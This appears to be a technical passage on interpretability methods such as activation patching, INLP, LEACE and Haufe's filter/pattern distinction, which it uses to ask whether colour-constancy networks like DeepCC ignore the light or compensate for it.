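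### Swapping the stored light

Suppose that s and n are independent and each has variance 1. As before, the ignoring network reads (s, n) with weights (1, 0), and the compensating network reads (s + n, n) with weights (1, −1). Call the two numbers in each layer the surface entry and the light entry. An experimenter now replaces the light entry with n′, its value in the same scene under another lamp:

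ignoring: (s, n′) → s

compensating: (s + n, n′) → s + n − n′

For a surface that reflects 10% of the light under 1,000 units of illumination, the compensating layer holds (2, 3). Patching in the light entry from a scene with 100 units gives (2, 2) and raises the output from −1 to 0. The output for this dark surface now corresponds to reflecting 100% of the light. Compensation should produce this error, because a surface that sends out so much light under a dim lamp would have to be very pale.

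The direction of the change also distinguishes a network that uses the light as a cue from one that compensates for only 80% of it, even though both output s + 0.2n. The table shows how much each output changes when the experimenter raises n by 1 in one entry or in both.

| Network | Layer | Reader | n raised in light entry only | n raised in surface entry only | n raised in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
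| Ignoring | (s, n) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compensating | (s + n, n) | (1, −1) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Cue-using | (s, n) | (1, 0.2) | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Partly compensating | (s + n, n) | (1, −0.8) | −0.8 | +1 | +0.2 |

When a network compensates for the nuisance, two effects of opposite sign cancel at least partly, whereas a network that ignores it has nothing to cancel. Changing the light in the scene changes both entries at once, so we can see only their total, shown in the last column.

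Partial compensation can be optimal. Soatto distinguishes finding the single value of a nuisance that best explains an image from averaging over all its possible values. If the light entry contains noise with variance 0.25 and all the variables are normally distributed, averaging over the possible lights gives the best estimate of s, with weights of about (0.83, −0.67). The output still rises by 0.17 for each unit of light, because subtracting more of the noisy value would add more error than it removed.

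The result of the swap also depends on the direction of the patch. A probe for the light has weights (0, 1) on both layers, so patching along those weights replaces only the light entry. But when the lamp changes, the compensating layer's activations move along (1, 1). Patching along that direction replaces the light in both entries, giving (s + n′, n′), and the output stays at s. An experimenter who patches along the probe's weights would therefore conclude that the network uses the light, while patching along the difference between two lightings would lead to the opposite conclusion.

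### Two erasers, opposite verdicts

The same difference between directions makes two standard erasers disagree. INLP deletes the light entry, because that is where the probe's weights point. LEACE subtracts the predicted light along the covariances of the two entries with n. These are (1, 1) in the compensating layer, so LEACE gives

(s + n, n) − n(1, 1) = (s, 0)

| Edit | Ignoring layer | Its output | Compensating layer | Its output |
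|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (s, n) | s | (s + n, n) | s |
| One step of INLP | (s, 0) | s | (s + n, 0) | s + n |
| LEACE | (s, 0) | s | (s, 0) | s |

After one step of INLP, the compensating network responds to every change in the light as if the surface had changed. After LEACE, it performs perfectly. The two methods would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the network depends on the stored light. Running INLP to the end wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the remaining entry, s + n, still predicts the light with an R² of 0.5. The next step would delete that entry too and leave the network with no information about the surface.

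LEACE can't detect compensation when the reader is linear. If the reader has weights w, the edit changes its output by −(n̂/v)(w·c), where n̂ is the probe's prediction of the light, v is the variance of that prediction and c lists the covariances of the activations with the light. The product w·c is the covariance of the output with the light. If this covariance is zero, LEACE leaves the output unchanged, whether the network ignores the light or compensates for it perfectly. If later layers are nonlinear, LEACE can change the output in other ways, so a null result is less predictable.

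### Patterns and filters

Haufe and colleagues described the underlying distinction in 2014, in a paper on interpreting linear models of brain recordings. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a variable from the data. A pattern shows how the data change when the variable changes. For a probe with weights w, the pattern is

pattern = Σw / variance of w·h

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the compensating layer, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which gives the following results:

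| Variable | Filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Light, n | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Reflectance, s | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

The filter for reflectance puts a weight of −1 on the light entry, which contains no information about reflectance, to cancel the light in the surface entry. Haufe and colleagues warned that researchers who read a brain decoder's weights as a map of where the brain represents something will make mistakes, because a decoder can give weight to a signal only to cancel it. The same warning applies to a network's own weights. A large weight on a unit that responds to lighting may mean that the network uses lighting as evidence for its answer or that it is cancelling the effect of lighting on other units.

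INLP deletes the light's filter, and LEACE subtracts along the light's pattern. With a linear reader, we can use these two directions to define the two cases. The output is invariant to the light if the reader's weights are perpendicular to the light's pattern. This is true in both networks, since (1, 0)·(0, 1) = 0 and (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0. The network also ignores the light if the reader's weights are perpendicular to the light's filter. This is true in the ignoring network but not in the compensating one, where (1, −1)·(0, 1) = −1.

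### Which axes count?

Output invariance is a property of the network alone, but whether the network ignores the light or compensates for it also depends on the axes chosen for the layer. If an invertible matrix A turns the layer h into Ah, patterns are multiplied by A, while readers and unregularised filters are multiplied by the transpose of A⁻¹. This preserves the product of reader and pattern, which is used to test invariance, but generally changes the product of reader and filter, which is used to test whether the network ignores the light.

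The two networks are the same network in suitable linear coordinates, so no method that gives the same result in all linear coordinates can distinguish them. This is why linear probes could not separate the two cases, and why LEACE fails too. Changing the coordinates multiplies c by A and leaves n̂ and v unchanged, so LEACE makes the same edit in any linear coordinates. INLP can tell the networks apart only because it depends on which directions are perpendicular.

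An experimenter therefore needs a reason to prefer some axes over others. The architecture often provides one:

- **Neurons.** Functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons beforehand changes what the network computes.
- **Tokens.** In a transformer, only attention moves information between tokens. Near the input, some tokens cover the surface and others cover the wall.
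- **Paths.** If one connection carries the surface signal and another carries the wall signal, an experimenter can patch either connection without touching the other.

Another option is to choose an inner product, which fixes lengths and angles but not individual axes. No rotation can turn (s, n) into (s + n, n), because that changes the angle between two directions. In a network without noise, the ordinary inner product on neurons is only a convention, but noise can justify it. If every entry receives independent noise with variance σ², the output noise is σ² in the ignoring network and 2σ² in the compensating one, and rotating the layer changes neither value.

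These choices may lead to different conclusions about the same layer. A network could compensate for the light across tokens, by subtracting the wall's signal from the surface's, even if no single neuron encodes the light on its own. A claim that a network compensates is incomplete if it leaves out which units' signals cancel.

### Changing the evidence about the light

At the input, the parts of the picture are natural units. A conflict test changes the evidence about the light but not the light on the object. In the example, the experimenter leaves the surface's signal at s + n and changes the wall's signal from n to n′. Any network that judges reflectance correctly in ordinary scenes by subtracting the wall's signal will now answer s + n − n′.

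The discarding, ignoring and compensating networks all make this error, just as they were all wrong when the wall was really grey. A conflict test can therefore show that a network compensates relative to parts of the image, and which parts it relies on and how heavily. It can't show which layer does the subtraction, or whether any unit represents the light at an intermediate step.

Conflict tests can also show which cues have more influence. Foster describes an experiment in which the average colour of a pattern suggested one light and its brightest patch suggested another. People's estimates of the light mostly followed the average, except in the patterns with the fewest patches.

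Removing a cue gives weaker evidence that a network relies on it than making it conflict with other cues. A network may do worse without the cue because it relied on it, or because the altered image looks unlike its training images. When cues conflict, we can predict the direction and approximate size of the error that reliance on the cue would cause, and an unfamiliar image alone would be unlikely to produce the same error. Removing a cue also allows such a prediction if its absence should lead to a particular wrong estimate of the lighting. The lightness network of Flachot, Patel and colleagues made this kind of error when the shadows disappeared from the floor.

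### What colour-constancy networks rely on

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, ran both kinds of test. They rendered a room with an object floating in it and six coloured patches on the back wall, and trained networks to identify the object's surface colour from 1,600 possibilities under many natural lights. The main network, DeepCC, has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. A control network, Deep65, has the same architecture but saw only one neutral light in training. For four new lights, they measured

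constancy index = 1 − (size of the colour error) / (size of the colour shift caused by the light)

The index is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error as large as the shift.

| Test images | DeepCC, median index | ResNet-50, median index |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Patches removed | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Patches coloured as if under neutral light | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| Whole room under neutral light, object under the test light | −0.46 | −0.32 |

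The last row is a conflict test in which the surroundings suggest neutral light. If n is measured relative to neutral, a network that uses the surroundings to correct for the light should subtract 0 and output s + n, as the compensating network does after one step of INLP. DeepCC's median error was 11.4 units on a scale of perceived colour difference, compared with 11.3 for Deep65 on the same images. A calculation that made no correction gave 9.4. Flachot and colleagues conclude that DeepCC relies solely on the surroundings to correct for the light.

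The index measures the size of an error but not its direction, so it can't show by itself that DeepCC attributed the light's colour to the object. Deep65 was trained only on rooms under neutral light, so nothing in its training taught it to separate the light's colour from the surface's. If DeepCC makes errors of almost the same size, it is probably also attributing the light's colour to the object in these pictures.

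DeepCC and ResNet-50 had the same median index on normal images but relied on different evidence. ResNet-50 and three other networks did almost as well without the patches, whereas DeepCC did much worse. Removing the patches lowered accuracy by about 20% to 60% across copies of DeepCC with different random starts. Hiding the red patch alone lowered accuracy by 9.9% on average and hiding the yellow one by 8.9%, but hiding the white one lowered it by only 0.1%. A network that worked like the example with the white wall would have relied on the white patch. The differences between patches also suggest that the losses weren't simply a reaction to unfamiliar images.

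Flachot and colleagues also tested whether DeepCC estimates one light for the whole scene and divides it out. Dividing out the true light gave a median error of 2.9, while DeepCC's was 0. They infer that DeepCC uses a better strategy than a single global correction, perhaps correcting different parts of the image differently. The comparison favours DeepCC somewhat, because it chooses from a fixed list of colours and so can be exactly right.

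Flachot and colleagues trained a linear probe for surface colour on each layer. The probes did equally well with and without the patches on the first two convolutional layers, but did better with the patches from the third layer on. Because these probes predicted the surface's colour and not the light's, they don't show whether a layer still encoded the light's colour or what later layers did with it. Flachot and colleagues say that the exact mechanism is still unclear.

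*Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) compared people in virtual reality with a network that predicts the surface colour at every pixel. The task was to pick out a grey lizard from five lizards of different colours under coloured light. A constancy index of 100 means choosing the lizard with the right reflectance, and 0 means choosing the one that reflects the same light as the grey lizard did under neutral light. In each test, one cue either stopped changing with the light or gave misleading information about it. The table shows the change in the index, in points.

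| Cue made misleading | Network, indoors | People, indoors | Network, outdoors | People, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the leaf under the lizard | −17 | −24 | −16 | −14 |
| Brightest object | −0.1 | −8 | −11 | −1 |
| Average colour, by adding objects | −37 | −23 | −64 | −14 |
| Average colour, by recolouring the scene | −87 | −76 | −78 | −73 |

Recolouring the scene so that its average shifted against the light almost eliminated the network's constancy, so that constancy clearly depends on the colours of other surfaces. The middle rows are less reliable because the brightest object was missing from many of the test screenshots. Also, when the researchers added objects, the network's outputs for the five lizards were often so close together that small differences could change the index greatly.

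Heidari-Gorji and colleagues suggest that their network resembles human vision because it relies on relations between surfaces and doesn't first estimate the light. Its training didn't require it to output the light, but it could still compute an estimate in a hidden layer. Its failures don't rule this out, because the Gray World algorithm, which explicitly estimates the light from the average colour of the image, lost about 85 points in the recoloured indoor scene. Subtracting an average gives the same result as averaging ratios, so no change to the image could distinguish those two methods.

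An experimenter could test DeepCC more directly by patching its convolutional layers, which preserve spatial position. The patch would replace the back wall's activations with those from the same room under another light, leaving the object's activations unchanged. If later layers still use the wall to correct the object's colour, the network's output should shift away from the colour of the new light. Repeating the patch at each layer would show where the shift disappears. From that depth on, either the object's activations already include the correction or the network no longer uses the wall.
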